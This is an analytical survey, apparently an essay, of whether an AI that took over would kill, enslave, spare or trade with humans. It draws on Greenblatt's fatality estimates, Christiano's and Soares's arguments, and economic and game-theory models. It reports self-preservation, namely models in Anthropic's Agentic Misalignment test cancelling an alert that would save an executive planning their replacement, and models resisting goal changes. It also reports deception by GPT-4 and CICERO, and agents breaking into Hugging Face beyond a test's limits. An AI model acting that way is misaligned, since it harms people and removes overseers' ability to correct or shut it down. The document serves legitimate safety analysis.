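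An AI that took over early would meet both of Domar's conditions, because it would have plenty of land but few robots, and it would be both the government and the landowner. But it might not need to own anyone. Russian landowners wanted serfdom partly because rival landowners were luring their peasants away. A single AI would have no rivals for labour, and if it also controlled all the farmland, people would have to work for it to eat. Domar's reasoning is therefore at least as good a case for control through dependence as for open coercion.

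Some conquerors wanted land much more than labour. Wolfe's *Land, Labor, and Difference* compares how colonisers exploited the land and labour of African Americans, Native Americans, Afro-Brazilians and Australian Aborigines. Even in one place, colonisers could want one people's land and another's labour. In the 1830s, the United States government forced the Cherokee and other nations off their land in the south-east, and planters brought enslaved people of African descent to grow cotton on much of it.

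Wolfe's *Settler colonialism and the elimination of the native* (2006) distinguishes the elimination of a native society from genocide, although elimination has sometimes taken that form. Settlers could break up a society by expelling its members or absorbing them into their own. Neither option would be much use to an AI that wanted the whole surface of the Earth for its factories, because it would have nowhere to send people and couldn't absorb them as settlers absorbed native children.

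This history supports the claim that conquerors' needs matter at least as much as how easily they could kill. It also shows that people can be useful to their conquerors and still have little protection. On the Caribbean island of Hispaniola, Spanish colonists forced the native Taíno to mine gold. Within about fifty years, disease, overwork and violence had killed nearly all of them, and the colonists, who still wanted labour, were bringing in enslaved Africans to replace them.

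Unlike any human conqueror, an AI could get labour from a factory. In Domar's account, landowners free their slaves when labour is abundant because they still find it worth paying workers enough to live on. Robots don't eat, so an AI could keep building them until a person's work was worth less than the food needed to keep that person alive. Whether this would happen depends on what machines cost compared with human upkeep. If it did, the end of slavery wouldn't lead to paid work, and people would need some other claim on the AI to survive.

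### A human ruler with an obedient AI

People could also be enslaved by a human whose AI did exactly what it was told. A person would still be in charge, so this wouldn't be an AI takeover. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that making powerful AI obedient reduces the danger of a takeover but creates a danger of misuse. Whoever controlled such a system could take power in secret or manipulate a population into accepting them as its leader. If several people each controlled one, any of them might try to subjugate everyone else.

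A human ruler might want subjects even if their work was worthless. Domar notes that in Russian fiction of the early nineteenth century, a landowner's standing depended more on how many "souls" (registered male peasants) he owned than on how much land he had. He also allows that people may keep slaves for prestige after slavery is no longer profitable. A dictator might likewise want crowds, servants or believers, and robots might be a poor substitute. An indifferent AI would not care about prestige, so lasting enslavement is easier to explain under a human ruler than under a misaligned AI.

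A ruler who controlled a superintelligent AI might still kill his subjects. Past tyrants needed soldiers to fight for them and farmers to feed the soldiers, which limited how many people they could kill. A ruler whose AI ran the army and the farms would not have this limit.

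## The case that it would leave people alive without power

An AI with its own robots would have no use for human workers, but it might still let people live if sparing them used almost none of its resources. Paul Christiano and Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, think a takeover would be a disaster that could easily kill billions. They also think many people might well survive, though with no say over what the AI did with the rest of the universe.

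Greenblatt gave his reasons in September 2025 in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*. If misaligned AIs take over, he thinks there is about a 25% chance of extinction, and he expects about half of the people now alive to die, averaged across possible outcomes. He warns that these are low-effort notes on a very speculative topic. He accepts Soares's point that AIs with all the power and no reason to keep people alive would end up killing everyone, but he thinks they would probably have such a reason.

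### What it would cost to spare people

Greenblatt and Christiano think an AI would gain so little by killing everyone (*G* in the earlier inequality) that even a tiny value placed on human survival (*V*) would outweigh the gain.

An AI would mainly save time by letting people die, because it would have to slow its industrial expansion at some point to keep them alive. Greenblatt suggests that it could build at full speed until it had enough industry to make shelters, then pause while it moved people into them. He thinks this would probably delay it by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. Building more in space, so that Earth stayed habitable, might take longer, but he thinks the delay would probably still be less than a year.

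As Soares pointed out, delay puts distant galaxies out of reach, but this happens over billions of years. If an AI lost its reachable resources at a steady rate over ten billion years, a month's delay would lose it one part in 120 billion. Greenblatt estimates that keeping people alive would reduce what the AIs eventually have by well under a billionth.

Christiano points out that a trillionth of what the world produces in a year is about $100, and that societies spend far more than that on protecting the environment, sparing people they mostly don't care about, and honouring gods they are fairly sure don't exist. He concludes that even a tiny preference for or against human survival would matter more to an AI than the resources it could gain by killing people. So even if sparing people took very few resources, an AI with a slight wish to be rid of them might still kill them.

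Greenblatt describes several cases in which an AI's slight care for people wouldn't be enough to save them. An impatient AI might count a month's delay as a serious loss, although he thinks impatient AIs would be less likely to seize power and more willing to accept a deal with people. Several AIs might be racing one another, which is the danger that worries Christiano most. An AI might also never get round to saving people, since humans and their organisations are bad at acting on wishes that are tiny, easy to satisfy and unrelated to anything else they are doing. Greenblatt thinks an AI running a vast industrial expansion might do better, so he considers this failure plausible but unlikely.

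### How Greenblatt reaches his numbers

Greenblatt's estimate covers deaths from industrial expansion, from killing that helps an AI win or keep power, and from killing by an AI that actively wants people dead or changed.

He works through industrial expansion in the most detail. He estimates an 85% chance that the AIs would have at least a slight motive to keep people alive, and a 20% chance that a slight motive wouldn't be enough. He therefore puts the chance that a slight motive exists and is enough at around 70% (0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68).

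He then lowers the 20% to 15%, because there is perhaps a 30% chance that the AIs would care much more than slightly, which would probably overcome the obstacles. That raises the product to 0.72. After also allowing for the possibility that the AIs would not want to expand quickly, he estimates about a 25% chance that industrial expansion kills a large fraction of humanity, including a 15% chance that it kills everyone.

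He finds it harder to guess how many people an AI would kill to win power, which could be most of them or almost nobody. A weak AI would be more likely to kill on a large scale, but it might also want to keep human allies for a while. If industrial expansion doesn't cause extinction, he expects the takeover to kill about 25% of people on average, with a 5% chance that it kills everyone.

An AI might also want something specific from humans, because its training data is full of people. For example, it might rewire people's brains so that they approve of it. Greenblatt counts this as death, along with any other change that turns someone into a very different person without their informed consent. He thinks such motives are unlikely.

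| How people die | Chance of extinction | Other estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | 25% chance that a large fraction die; about 30% of people die on average |
| Killing to win or keep power | 5%, if expansion hasn't caused extinction | About 25% of people die on average |
| Killing or altering people for its own sake | 4% | 8% chance of many deaths |
| All causes | About 25% | About 50% of people die on average |

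The three chances of extinction add up to 24%, or about 22% if the risks are independent, and Greenblatt puts the total at about 25%. In the other 75% of cases, he expects about 35% of people to die. Those cases add about 26% (0.75 × 0.35) to the expected share of people who die, bringing it to roughly 50%. So about half of the deaths he expects occur in futures where humanity survives.

The answer depends on guesses, and Greenblatt has revised his. In a comment under *But why would the AI kill us?*, he first gave a 50% chance that a misaligned AI would kill more than 99% of people if it took over, and a two-thirds chance that it would kill everyone if it went that far. Together, these put the chance of extinction after a takeover at about 33%. He later changed his estimates to a 40% chance that more than half of people would die and a 20% chance that more than 99% would.

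Christiano's figures are similar. In 2023 he put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%, and the chance that most people would die within ten years of powerful AI because of a takeover at 11%. By those figures, roughly half of takeovers would kill most people. He asked readers to treat his numbers as having half a significant figure, and said he might answer 33% one day and 66% the next.

### Would a takeover kill half of humanity?

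In *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, Levin thinks highly of Greenblatt's work but expects a sharper split, with either relatively few deaths or extinction. He argues that people who saw that the oceans were about to boil would fight back, and would either stop the AI early or give it a reason to exterminate them. He also thinks societies hold up until their defences fail, and then collapse. Hospitals keep deaths down in a pandemic until they are overwhelmed, and an army can protect civilians from massacre until it loses.

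Levin compares a takeover with an air accident. Most accidents kill nobody, and about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board. Accidents that kill about half the passengers are rare because they require a narrow range of speeds and angles. Levin gives a 29% chance that humans go extinct or that only a tiny remnant survives in something like a zoo, an 8% chance that superintelligence kills between 1% and 99% of people, and a 63% chance that it kills fewer than 1%. These figures include futures in which no AI takes over. If one does, he expects about 89% of people to die.

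The comparison with aircraft is loose, because passengers all crash together while humanity is spread over a planet. Past disasters have often killed an intermediate share of a population. The Black Death, for example, killed something like a third to a half of Europeans. Levin's point about resistance is better. Greenblatt's AI can shelter people with few resources only if they cooperate, and several billion people might not go willingly into shelters built by the AI that had just conquered them.

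*AI Reference Classes* (Freitas Groff, 2023) also distinguishes between losing power and dying. It gathers past events that an AI takeover might resemble and uses them to set starting probabilities. By these estimates, the share of control over the world that AI is expected to gain is far larger than the chance of human extinction. Freitas Groff calls the exercise rough and non-academic, and its results depend on which events are included.

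### Why an AI might care a little

Christiano's argument that an AI might care slightly about people starts with humans, the only highly intelligent species we know. People eat cows but wouldn't kill them for an arbitrarily small benefit. He thinks humanity would spend well over a millionth of its resources on protecting whatever weaker creatures happened to exist, even though evolution didn't select for this.

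An AI's preferences would probably be messy too. The more separate preferences it has, the better the chance that at least one of them is for leaving people alone. Training would hardly select against a kindness that used only a trillionth of the AI's resources.

Yudkowsky replies that human kindness depends on a string of accidents. Our ancestors needed to trade favours, lived mostly among allies, and understood others by imagining being in their place. An AI would have a different history, so he sees almost no chance that it would end up kind. But Christiano argues from the same list that if many unrelated accidents each made humans kinder, other minds would probably have helpful accidents of their own. Developers already train AIs to imitate people, many of whom are kind, and to behave kindly themselves.

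But Christiano finds one opposing argument compelling. Evolution shaped people's feelings before they were clever enough to reason around them, whereas developers can keep training an AI as it becomes more intelligent. If kindness were a real handicap in that training, it would eventually disappear.

Humans are also a less encouraging example than Christiano suggests. They have driven many species to extinction for modest profits, often without noticing until it was too late. Most of the people responsible would probably have said they would rather the animals survived. Greenblatt considers it unlikely that an AI would fail in this way, by having a real preference but never acting on it.

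### Payment from other powerful beings

When a commenter asked Greenblatt where the confidence in his estimate came from, he guessed that about 40% of it came from the chance that an AI would care about people for its own reasons, and 60% from the chance that some other powerful being would give it something in return for keeping them alive.

In the simplest version, an AI that spread through space might one day meet an alien civilisation that was sorry to see other species destroyed. If the AI expected this, it could keep people alive now and ask the aliens for something in return later. Since keeping people alive would take so few of its resources, the aliens wouldn't have to give much.

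Other versions involve parties who never meet or exchange messages. In acausal trade, each side predicts what the other would do and acts on that prediction. Suppose humans elsewhere in a very large universe kept control of their own AI. They could use some of their resources to make what our AI wants, but only if they predicted that it would spare the people here. If our AI predicted their decision, it would have a reason to spare us.

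The possibility of being in a simulation could give an AI a similar reason to treat people well. A successful civilisation could run simulated AIs that wrongly believe they have conquered their world, and reward those that treat their humans well. A real conqueror that couldn't rule out being one of them might behave well too. In another version, an AI treats its own choice as evidence about what similar minds elsewhere will choose. If it is kind to those weaker than itself, it can expect more of those minds to respect what it values.

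Soares doubts that anyone would spend resources on this. A distant civilisation willing to help strangers would have countless other ways to use its resources, and he asks why it would choose humans over giant gold obelisks. He finds it more plausible that an AI would store scans of human brains and sell those, which most people would regard as death. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, notes that humans elsewhere would have something to offer only if they had controlled their own superintelligence, so the version of the argument that relies on them fails if nobody can.

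Greenblatt answers that a tiny fraction of the universe's powerful beings would be enough, since sparing people would take so few resources, and that some aliens may be more competent than we are. He also allows that trade could make things worse, because someone might trade with an AI to have it hurt people as a threat. He thinks the result would probably be worse than death.

These trades are the least secure part of the case for survival. Nobody has found any of the trading partners, and the trades also require an AI to accept the reasoning behind them, which Greenblatt agrees it might not. He puts the chance that an AI would be kind enough to spare people without such trades at roughly 50%. If that replaces the 85% in his calculation, the chance that an AI has a strong enough motive to spare people falls from 72% to about 43%. The chance that industrial expansion kills a large part of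 humanity would then be more than 50%, about double his figure.

One commenter on the Redwood Research notes gave only a 10–15% chance that an AI would have any of these motives. By that estimate, the same steps would lead to mass death about nine times in ten.

### A slight preference may buy nothing

Another commenter argued that Greenblatt had confused caring slightly about something with giving up a small share of one's resources for it. In the commenter's example, a shopper would pay $5 for a peach and five cents for an apple. She likes apples a little, but if there are enough peaches, she buys only peaches rather than spending 1% of her fruit budget on apples.

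Let *R* be everything the AI could eventually own, and *f* the fraction it would lose by sparing people. Ignoring the cost of killing them, it spares them if

*V* > *f* × *R*

Even if keeping people alive took only a tiny fraction *f* of the resources *R* within an AI's reach, that could still be a lot if *R* is enormous. A billionth of the reachable universe might be a whole galaxy, with a hundred billion stars. If the value *V* that the AI places on people's survival doesn't grow with *R*, it could sincerely prefer that people lived and still want the galaxy more.

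Greenblatt replies that by slight care he means a willingness to give up that fraction, however much it turns out to be worth. He finds this kind of care natural because people often have it. Even someone who tries to do the most good probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain another galaxy. He concedes that an AI that cared only about how matter ends up arranged would have no reason to favour the people who already exist.

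This answer makes the argument consistent, but it also makes the 85% a stronger claim than it first appears. The AI must believe it shouldn't kill people even for a very large gain, or expect someone else to give it something worth nearly as much for sparing them, so some fondness for people isn't enough.

### Care that people would hate

An AI might care about people and still treat them terribly. Soares thinks that an AI's weak preferences about humans would probably become distorted, and that keeping today's people around would be unlikely to be the best way to satisfy those preferences. An AI that liked human company might prefer to design better companions. Even an AI that wanted to grant people's wishes could ruin their lives, because people often wish for things that would harm them, and it isn't clear what granting a baby's wishes would mean.

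Christiano replies that this makes ordinary decency sound far more difficult than it is. Most people who wanted to help a weaker species would try something else if that species hated their plan. The weaker species could avoid being murdered without a perfect theory of its own interests, as long as the stronger one listened when it objected.

Soares said this exchange had made him think it somewhat more likely that a misaligned AI would keep existing people and warp them into something it preferred, rather than kill them. He also wasn't sure he would put the chance of their deaths above 90%.

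Habryka questions whether an AI would stay kind to existing people if it thought harder about why it should. It might find no good reason to value them over better people it could create. He suspects he might reach the same conclusion if he thought for long enough. Christiano doubts that humanity, on reflection, would give up 99% of its concern for existing creatures, and he thinks most people would be surprised to hear that it might. Neither has much evidence, since nobody has observed a superintelligent mind reflecting.

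### Life in the shelters

People might survive but lose Earth. Greenblatt says an AI with only an extremely small motive to keep people alive might boil the oceans and destroy all other life while people sat in shelters. Preserving people would take fewer resources than preserving the planet, and keeping them only as computer copies would take fewer still.

Another commenter thought life in a shelter was too specific an outcome to expect. An AI that cared only a little about people might prefer to copy their minds into a computer, and might offer them such a high standard of living there that most would eventually agree. Greenblatt thinks it would be natural for an AI to leave people in their bodies if they regard copying as death. He adds that once the AI's expansion was under way, it could give humanity an entire star and give up almost nothing, and that its main loss would come from the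 delay at the beginning.

In his reply to Greenblatt, Soares stressed that they agree on the main point, that a rogue superintelligence would permanently ruin the future and people would at best live like zoo animals. In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, a page on their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares still say AI is overwhelmingly more likely to kill everyone. They compare survival to drinking poison and being saved by a brilliant doctor but left paralysed from the neck down.

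Greenblatt thinks it should make little difference to most people's plans whether extinction after a takeover is 10% or 90% likely, because humanity would lose its future either way. That makes sense for someone deciding whether to prevent a takeover. The probability matters more to someone who mainly wants to know whether her children would live, and most people probably care more about their children's survival than about who controls distant galaxies.

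### What today's models seem to value

Researchers can't test whether a superintelligence would care about people, but they can study how current AI models value human lives. Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, repeatedly asked language models to choose between two outcomes and inferred the values that best explained their choices. Larger models chose more consistently. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, chose as if one Japanese life were worth about ten American lives, and as if its own wellbeing mattered more than that of a middle-class American.

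A model that values some lives at a tenth of others has bad values, but it isn't indifferent to those lives. However, the comparison between countries only weighs lives against other lives, so it doesn't show what fraction of its resources an AI would give up to save anyone. The answers may also be less stable than they look. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) found that the cultural preferences models express can change considerably with the format of the questions.

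In one scenario from Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), an executive who plans to replace an AI model is trapped in a server room where conditions will soon kill him. The model can cancel the alert that would bring help. Most of the models tested were willing to cancel it, although Anthropic had deliberately made the situation extremely contrived.

This result is worrying, but it is stronger evidence about killing for power than about industrial expansion. The model would have lost its position if the executive had survived. Greenblatt claims only that slight care might protect people when an AI has almost nothing to lose by sparing them. Nobody has tested models on a choice like that, and doing so would be hard because a model has nothing at stake when it answers a question about galaxies.

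Soares doesn't think kind words from a language model are much evidence of kindness. A system trained on human writing learns to predict what a caring person would write, and it could do this well without caring.

Levin thinks that when current systems defy people, it is usually because they have slipped into a deluded or knowingly malicious persona. A superintelligence that failed in this way might kill people even if doing so badly harmed its own interests and sparing them would take only billionths of its resources.

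Current models are evidence against the idea that training on human writing must produce an AI whose behaviour shows no concern for people. But any such concern might not survive in a far more capable system. One commenter on Greenblatt's notes thought that today's models show some kindness, but gave about even odds that an AI able to reason about its own goals would pursue only the strongest of them. A slight concern for people would then have no effect on what the AI did.

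## The case that it would trade or coexist with people

Some writers think a misaligned AI would probably trade with people, keep out of their way or ignore them, rather than kill or enslave them. They think peace would usually get the AI more of what it wants than conflict would, so their arguments, unlike Christiano and Greenblatt's, don't require it to care even slightly whether people live. These arguments are easy to believe for an AI that might lose a war, but harder to defend for one that could win quickly and lose almost nothing.

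### Wolves, bees and jellyfish

In the Ethiopian highlands, wolves wander among gelada monkeys without attacking the young, which would be easy prey. The usual explanation is that the monkeys help the wolves find rodents, while the wolves keep other predators away. Biologists call this mutualism, and it can exist between very unequal species. People could probably wipe out honeybees, but they keep them because bees pollinate crops.

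A species can also survive without being useful. Divers could try to clear a bay of jellyfish, but it is easier to dive somewhere else, and hardly anyone thinks about plankton. Some optimists about AI argue that avoidance and indifference like this are far more common than extermination, and that greater power gives no reason to expect otherwise. Technology that made it easier for an AI to kill people would also make it easier to cooperate with them or avoid them.

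The count is misleading because most species live in places that people have little use for. An AI that wanted the whole planet for its industry would have a use for every place where people live.

The claim about power is also wrong, because better technology can change an AI's choice even when it reduces the resources needed for both options by the same factor. Suppose removing people would gain an AI 60 units of resources but use up 100, while working around them would use up 20. The AI would lose 40 units by removing people and only 20 by working around them, so it would work around them. If better technology let it do either with a tenth of the resources, removing people would use up 10 units and working around them would use up 2. Removing people would then leave the AI 50 units better off, so it would remove them.

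The bees do better on this test than the jellyfish. People can easily kill bees but keep them because replacing their work would be expensive. So an AI that could easily defeat people might spare those whose work it couldn't easily replace, but it would have little reason to go around those who were merely in the way. Being kept like bees would still be disempowering, since beekeepers take the honey and decide where the hives go. Some optimists accept this and point out that pet cats no longer have to hunt for their food.

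Avoidance would look more likely if AI agents usually worked around people they could easily push aside. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is a small piece of evidence against avoidance, because the agents broke into the company when they could have stayed within the limits of their test.

### Why people don't trade with ants

People who doubt that an AI would trade with humans often say that humans don't trade with ants. Grace (2023), in *We don't trade with ants*, replies that ants could do plenty of useful work for humans. By her estimate, a colony of a million ants eats about $3 of food a day and might work for $5. One kind of ant can strip about 70 grams of meat a day from a carcass, probably more than the weight of the crumbs on the floor of a small cafeteria. A colony could therefore clean that floor for about $5 a day, while a human cleaner in the United States charges around $35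 an hour. Ants would have an even bigger advantage inside pipes or on the outside of a skyscraper.

People can't force ants to do useful work for them; they can only kill them. Grace thinks people don't trade with ants because they can't tell ants what they want or promise to pay them, and an ant might not remember the deal five minutes later. An AI could talk to people, so it wouldn't face this obstacle. Even a very simple bargain, such as people agreeing to leave a building so that the AI didn't have to kill them, could benefit both sides.

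She concedes that ants can do things people can't, while AI systems may eventually do everything people can. People would then be less useful to an AI than ants could be to us. She expects people to keep some niche uses for a while, perhaps even after an AI has taken all power from them.

Communication also makes threats possible. People can communicate with horses well enough to direct them, and they make horses work. An AI that could offer a miner wages could also tell him that his family wouldn't eat unless he worked. The communication that Grace's argument relies on therefore removes an obstacle to enslavement as well as to trade, and an AI that could easily win any conflict could choose whichever took fewer resources.

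An AI that kept paying people fairly when it could easily cheat or threaten them would be good evidence for Grace's view. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, describe an early case that gives mixed evidence. During a safety test, OpenAI's GPT-4 had to hire a worker online to solve a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. When the worker asked why it needed help, it pretended to be blind. It tried to hire the worker, as Grace would expect, but it also lied to him.

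### Whether a designed mind would want to dominate

Human Progress' *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?* argues that people who fear AI rule are projecting human nature onto machines. Humans want to dominate because natural selection favoured ancestors who beat their rivals. AI developers are more like the dog breeders who kept gentle animals and got rid of those that bit. Customers want friendly, accurate chatbots, and companies hurry to fix the ones that misbehave.

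Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety argues that competition between companies and armed forces is a kind of natural selection and will produce selfish AIs. Human Progress replies that whether AIs become selfish depends on who controls their reproduction. House cats are only partly domesticated because they pick their own mates, whereas people still decide which AI models to build and release.

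By that definition, though, an AI would stop being domesticated as soon as it took power, because it would decide which AIs to build next. Breeders also don't always want gentleness. Human Progress mentions dogs bred to fight, and an army might want an AI built for the same purpose.

The more serious objection is instrumental convergence, which gives an AI a reason to seize resources even if it has no urge to dominate. Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, applies it even to an AI whose job is to clean a factory. Betrayal can also be useful to an AI whose ancestors never fought over food or mates. Salib and Goldstein mention CICERO, an AI that Meta built to play the strategy game Diplomacy. It persuaded human players to form alliances and then broke them, which helped it win.

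The argument from evolution is still a good reason to doubt that an AI would be cruel or would want slaves for status. Unlike the arguments from nature and trade, it doesn't depend on how strong people are. An AI with no ambitions would have no reason to start even a war it was certain to win. But this protects people only if the AI's goals require very little.

Human Progress argues that developers should build AIs without any instinct for self-preservation, but acknowledges that thousands of years of breeding haven't removed that instinct from pigs. The evidence so far isn't encouraging, as Salib and Goldstein cite tests in which existing models resisted attempts to change their goals. The argument would be stronger if more capable models reliably let people switch them off in the middle of a task, even when they believed nobody would notice if they resisted.

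### Stealing, taxing and trading

Thompson, an economist, grants the pessimists most of their assumptions. He imagines an AI that gives no weight to human welfare, wants resources and is stronger than people. It needs zinc to make paperclips, and it can either buy the zinc from the people who own it or steal it.

He begins with an AI that a government can still punish. The threat of punishment deters the AI from stealing only if people would want to carry it out. Suppose the AI gains 5 from trading and 8 from getting away with theft, but loses 10 if it is punished. People lose 6 if they let the theft pass. If they would lose only 4 by punishing the AI, they will punish it, so the AI trades. If they would lose 9, they will put up with the theft, and the AI steals because it can foresee this.

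Next, Thompson supposes the AI is too strong to punish but has equally strong rivals. People can now move some of their zinc production to a rival's territory. An AI that thinks ahead takes less from them so that they will stay.

Finally, he supposes that one AI rules everywhere and nobody can leave. He borrows an idea from the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that a bandit who settles down and rules has a reason to take less than one who is passing through. Subjects who lose their whole harvest have little reason to plant another. Let *S* be what the AI gets in the first year if it takes everything, *L* the smaller amount it can take in each later year, and *T* what it would get every year from a moderate tax. Let *δ*, a number between 0 and 1, be the value it places on a unit of zinc next year compared with a unit now. The AI taxes people if

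*δ*(*S* − *L*) ≥ *S* − *T*

If taking everything yields 100 units in the first year and 20 in each later year, and taxation yields 50 every year, the AI prefers taxation as long as its discount factor, *δ*, is at least 0.625. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient, because an AI with backup copies doesn't die of old age. He warns that making AIs short-sighted to keep them from seeking power, as some safety researchers want to do, could make a powerful AI more destructive.

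People have some protection even if the AI will get only one chance to take from them. They can produce just enough to live on, which leaves little to steal. If the AI wants them to mine zinc, for example, it must pay in advance. Thompson adapts this argument from Peter Leeson's work on how people traded with bandits in west central Africa before colonisation.

| Situation | What the AI does | How people fare |
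|---|---|---|
| People can afford to punish theft | Trades | They sell at the market price |
| The AI is patient, and people can move to a rival's territory | Takes a moderate share | They lose part of what they make, but can leave |
| One patient AI rules everywhere | Taxes | They lose a share every year and can't leave |
| One impatient AI rules everywhere | Takes all it can | They lose nearly everything |
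| The AI has one chance to take, and people make only what they need | Pays in advance or ignores them | They sell at the market price or live at subsistence level |

Thompson concludes that the worst outcome would happen only if people can't punish the AI, they can't leave, and the AI is short-sighted.

His model leaves out a fourth danger, that the AI could replace people with machines. Suppose it could spend 1,000 units on machines that would then produce 90 units a year without human help. If *δ* is 0.9, taxing people for ever is worth 500 units to it today, while seizing their 100 units and installing the machines would leave it 90 units worse off, so it would keep the people. If *δ* is 0.99, taxing them is worth 5,000 units and replacing them is worth 8,010, so it would replace them. Once machines can produce more than the AI collects in tax, a very patient AI is more dangerous than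 a less patient one.

In a footnote, Thompson says that an AI might leave mining to people because it had better uses for its computing power. This is comparative advantage, the economic result that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at everything. His model works only if something like this holds permanently. He also suggests that people could bribe a self-sufficient AI to pollute less, but it is hard to see what they could offer an AI that needed nothing from them.

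Refusing to produce more than the bare minimum might also fail if the AI could force people to work. Thompson's model excludes this possibility, since the AI can only steal from people, trade with them or ignore them. But slave owners forced people to grow crops for them when those people would rather have grown only enough for themselves.

Researchers could test part of this by putting AI agents in charge of weaker producers in a long simulated economy. Thompson's view would gain support if the agents limited what they took from the producers, and much more if they still did so once they could buy machines to do the producers' work.

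### Whether taxation would be subjugation

Thompson describes his AI's tax as a kind of theft, because people get nothing in return. Human governments also collect taxes by force, but they usually provide roads and courts, and many can lose elections. People under a single all-powerful AI would have no vote and nowhere else to go, so they would be disempowered even if the tax were low.

Whether people would also be enslaved depends on how much control they kept over their work. A farmer who gave the AI a third of her crop but chose what to grow, and could stop farming, would be a heavily taxed subject. If the AI told her what to grow, punished her for stopping and left her only enough to stay fit, she would be a slave. In Thompson's model, the AI has the same incentive in both cases. He says an AI that enslaved people would be a "rational slave-owner" and would give them food, healthcare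 and education if this made them more productive.

An AI that limits its tax to protect its income could still take a great deal. Suppose each percentage point of tax lowers production by 1% of what it would be without tax. The AI would collect the most at a rate of 50%. Production would be halved, and people would keep a quarter of what they made before the tax.

Self-interest would stop the AI from hurting people only where hurting them reduced its income. The colonists' need for labour didn't save the Taíno on Hispaniola, for example.

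### Giving AI something to lose

Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein, a philosopher, are mainly concerned with AIs of roughly human ability, which might lose a war against people. The law now treats an AI as its developer's property, so a company can switch off or retrain any system whose goals it dislikes. This gives a misaligned AI and the people who fear it each a reason to strike first. Salib and Goldstein illustrate the problem with a game in which higher numbers are better:

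| | People attack | People leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| **The AI attacks** | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, people 0 |
| **The AI leaves people alone** | AI 0, people 5,000 | 3,000 each |

People and the AI face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, but both would be better off at peace. If people attack, the AI gets a payoff of 1,000 by fighting back and nothing if it doesn't. If people leave it alone, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by keeping the peace. People face the same choice, so both sides attack and get 1,000 each instead of 3,000.

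The obvious remedy is to promise the AI that nobody will delete it. People could still make it work for them, but it might get 1,500 by obeying while they got 3,500. Both sides would prefer this to the alternatives, which are 1,000 for the AI if it fights and 3,000 for people if they leave it alone. But this peace is fragile. If a successful surprise attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, there wouldn't be enough to give the AI more than 1,000 and people more than 3,000. The AI would also have to trust people to keep a promise that cost them money.

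A peace treaty wouldn't work either, because once one side had destroyed the other, no court would be left to enforce it. Salib and Goldstein would instead let AIs make contracts, own property and sue. An AI might design a vaccine in exchange for time on someone's computers, and a court could enforce a deal of that size. If each side gains 3 units per deal, each will have gained 5,001 units after 1,667 deals, more than either could get from a surprise attack. An AI with property would also have something to lose, so fines could deter it. Salib and Goldstein would not give AIs a right to privacy, or a right to copy or improve themselves.

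Salib and Goldstein don't account for the fact that later gains may be worth less than immediate ones. They say that doing so would usually just increase the number of deals needed. But more deals wouldn't always be enough. If each deal were worth 0.1% less than the one before, an endless series would add up to only 3,000 units. This problem would be small if AIs and people made millions of deals a day, because the value would hardly fall from one deal to the next.

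A more serious problem, which they acknowledge, is that the peace depends on trade having no foreseeable end. Suppose both sides knew that human work would be worthless to the AI in ten years. Each would want to attack before the trade ended and before the other side attacked, so each would have reason to move its attack earlier and earlier, until the best time to attack was today.

Even if trade could go on forever, peace would depend on trust. If each side expects the other to trade, both should trade, but a side that expects an attack should attack first. Salib and Goldstein hope that granting an AI legal rights would show it that people meant to cooperate. They also cite evidence that trade makes people more peaceful. In one experiment, Israelis given Israeli and Palestinian shares to trade became more likely to vote for peace. But this evidence may not apply to a superintelligent AI,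 because it comes from humans, who can usually do one another a good deal of harm.

Giving AIs rights could also make them harder to stop. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) discusses the fear that such rights would make it illegal to switch off a dangerous system, and answers that courts already balance conflicting human rights and could do the same here. *Against Coercion* (2026) proposes giving an AI permanent ownership of the computing power it needs and of its weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. If people couldn't take these back, they would have to trust the AI before knowing whether it intended to keep its side of the bargain.

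### If the AI could win cheaply

Salib and Goldstein imagine a war that each side has an even chance of winning and that would destroy 20% of all resources. Each side could expect to end up with 40%, so both would prefer a peaceful split that gave each of them more than 40%.

If the AI had a 99% chance of winning a war that would destroy only 1% of resources, it could expect to get about 98% of all resources by fighting, and people could expect about 1%. A peaceful bargain would still be possible, but it would leave people with only 1% to 2%. If the AI was certain to win and the war would destroy nothing, it would gain nothing by offering people a share.

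Salib and Goldstein accept that an arbitrarily powerful AI would have no reason to cooperate. But they think a very powerful AI could still have one, because to do without cooperation it would have to win before the losers had time to burn the crops or wreck the data centres. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) reaches a similar result with a game in which people choose whether to trust an AI or strike first. Conflict is the game's only stable outcome if the AI would do at least as well by fighting as by keeping the peace.

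A bargain made with an AI while it is weak may not last. *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (2026) points out that people could no longer enforce cooperation once AI surpassed them. An AI might honour thousands of contracts and use the profits to become powerful enough that it no longer had to. Salib and Goldstein would make its rights conditional on not using its wealth to become more dangerous, but enforcing that condition would require someone strong enough to take those rights away.

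A study could compare two copies of the same AI, one with enforceable contracts and property to lose and one without. If the copy with these rights resisted retraining less, that would support the idea that rights can make peace better for an AI than conflict. Researchers would need to repeat the test with stronger models to see whether the effect shrank as people became less able to harm the AI.

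Even a bargain that left people with a tiny share of output might keep them comfortable if the AI made the economy much larger. One per cent of what the world produces today is roughly $120 a year for each person, which is far too little to live on. If the economy were a thousand times larger, the same share would be about $120,000 a year each.

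## Whether an AI would need human workers

Human labour would give an AI a reason to keep people alive only while their work was worth more to it than the resources they used, whether it traded with them, taxed them or enslaved them. Under the principle of comparative advantage, even someone who is worse at everything can be worth trading with, and optimists often conclude that human work would always be worth enough. But the principle protects people only under conditions that might not hold with a superintelligence.

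### Hot dogs and buns

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024), Eliezer Yudkowsky explains comparative advantage with two imaginary countries that each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns.

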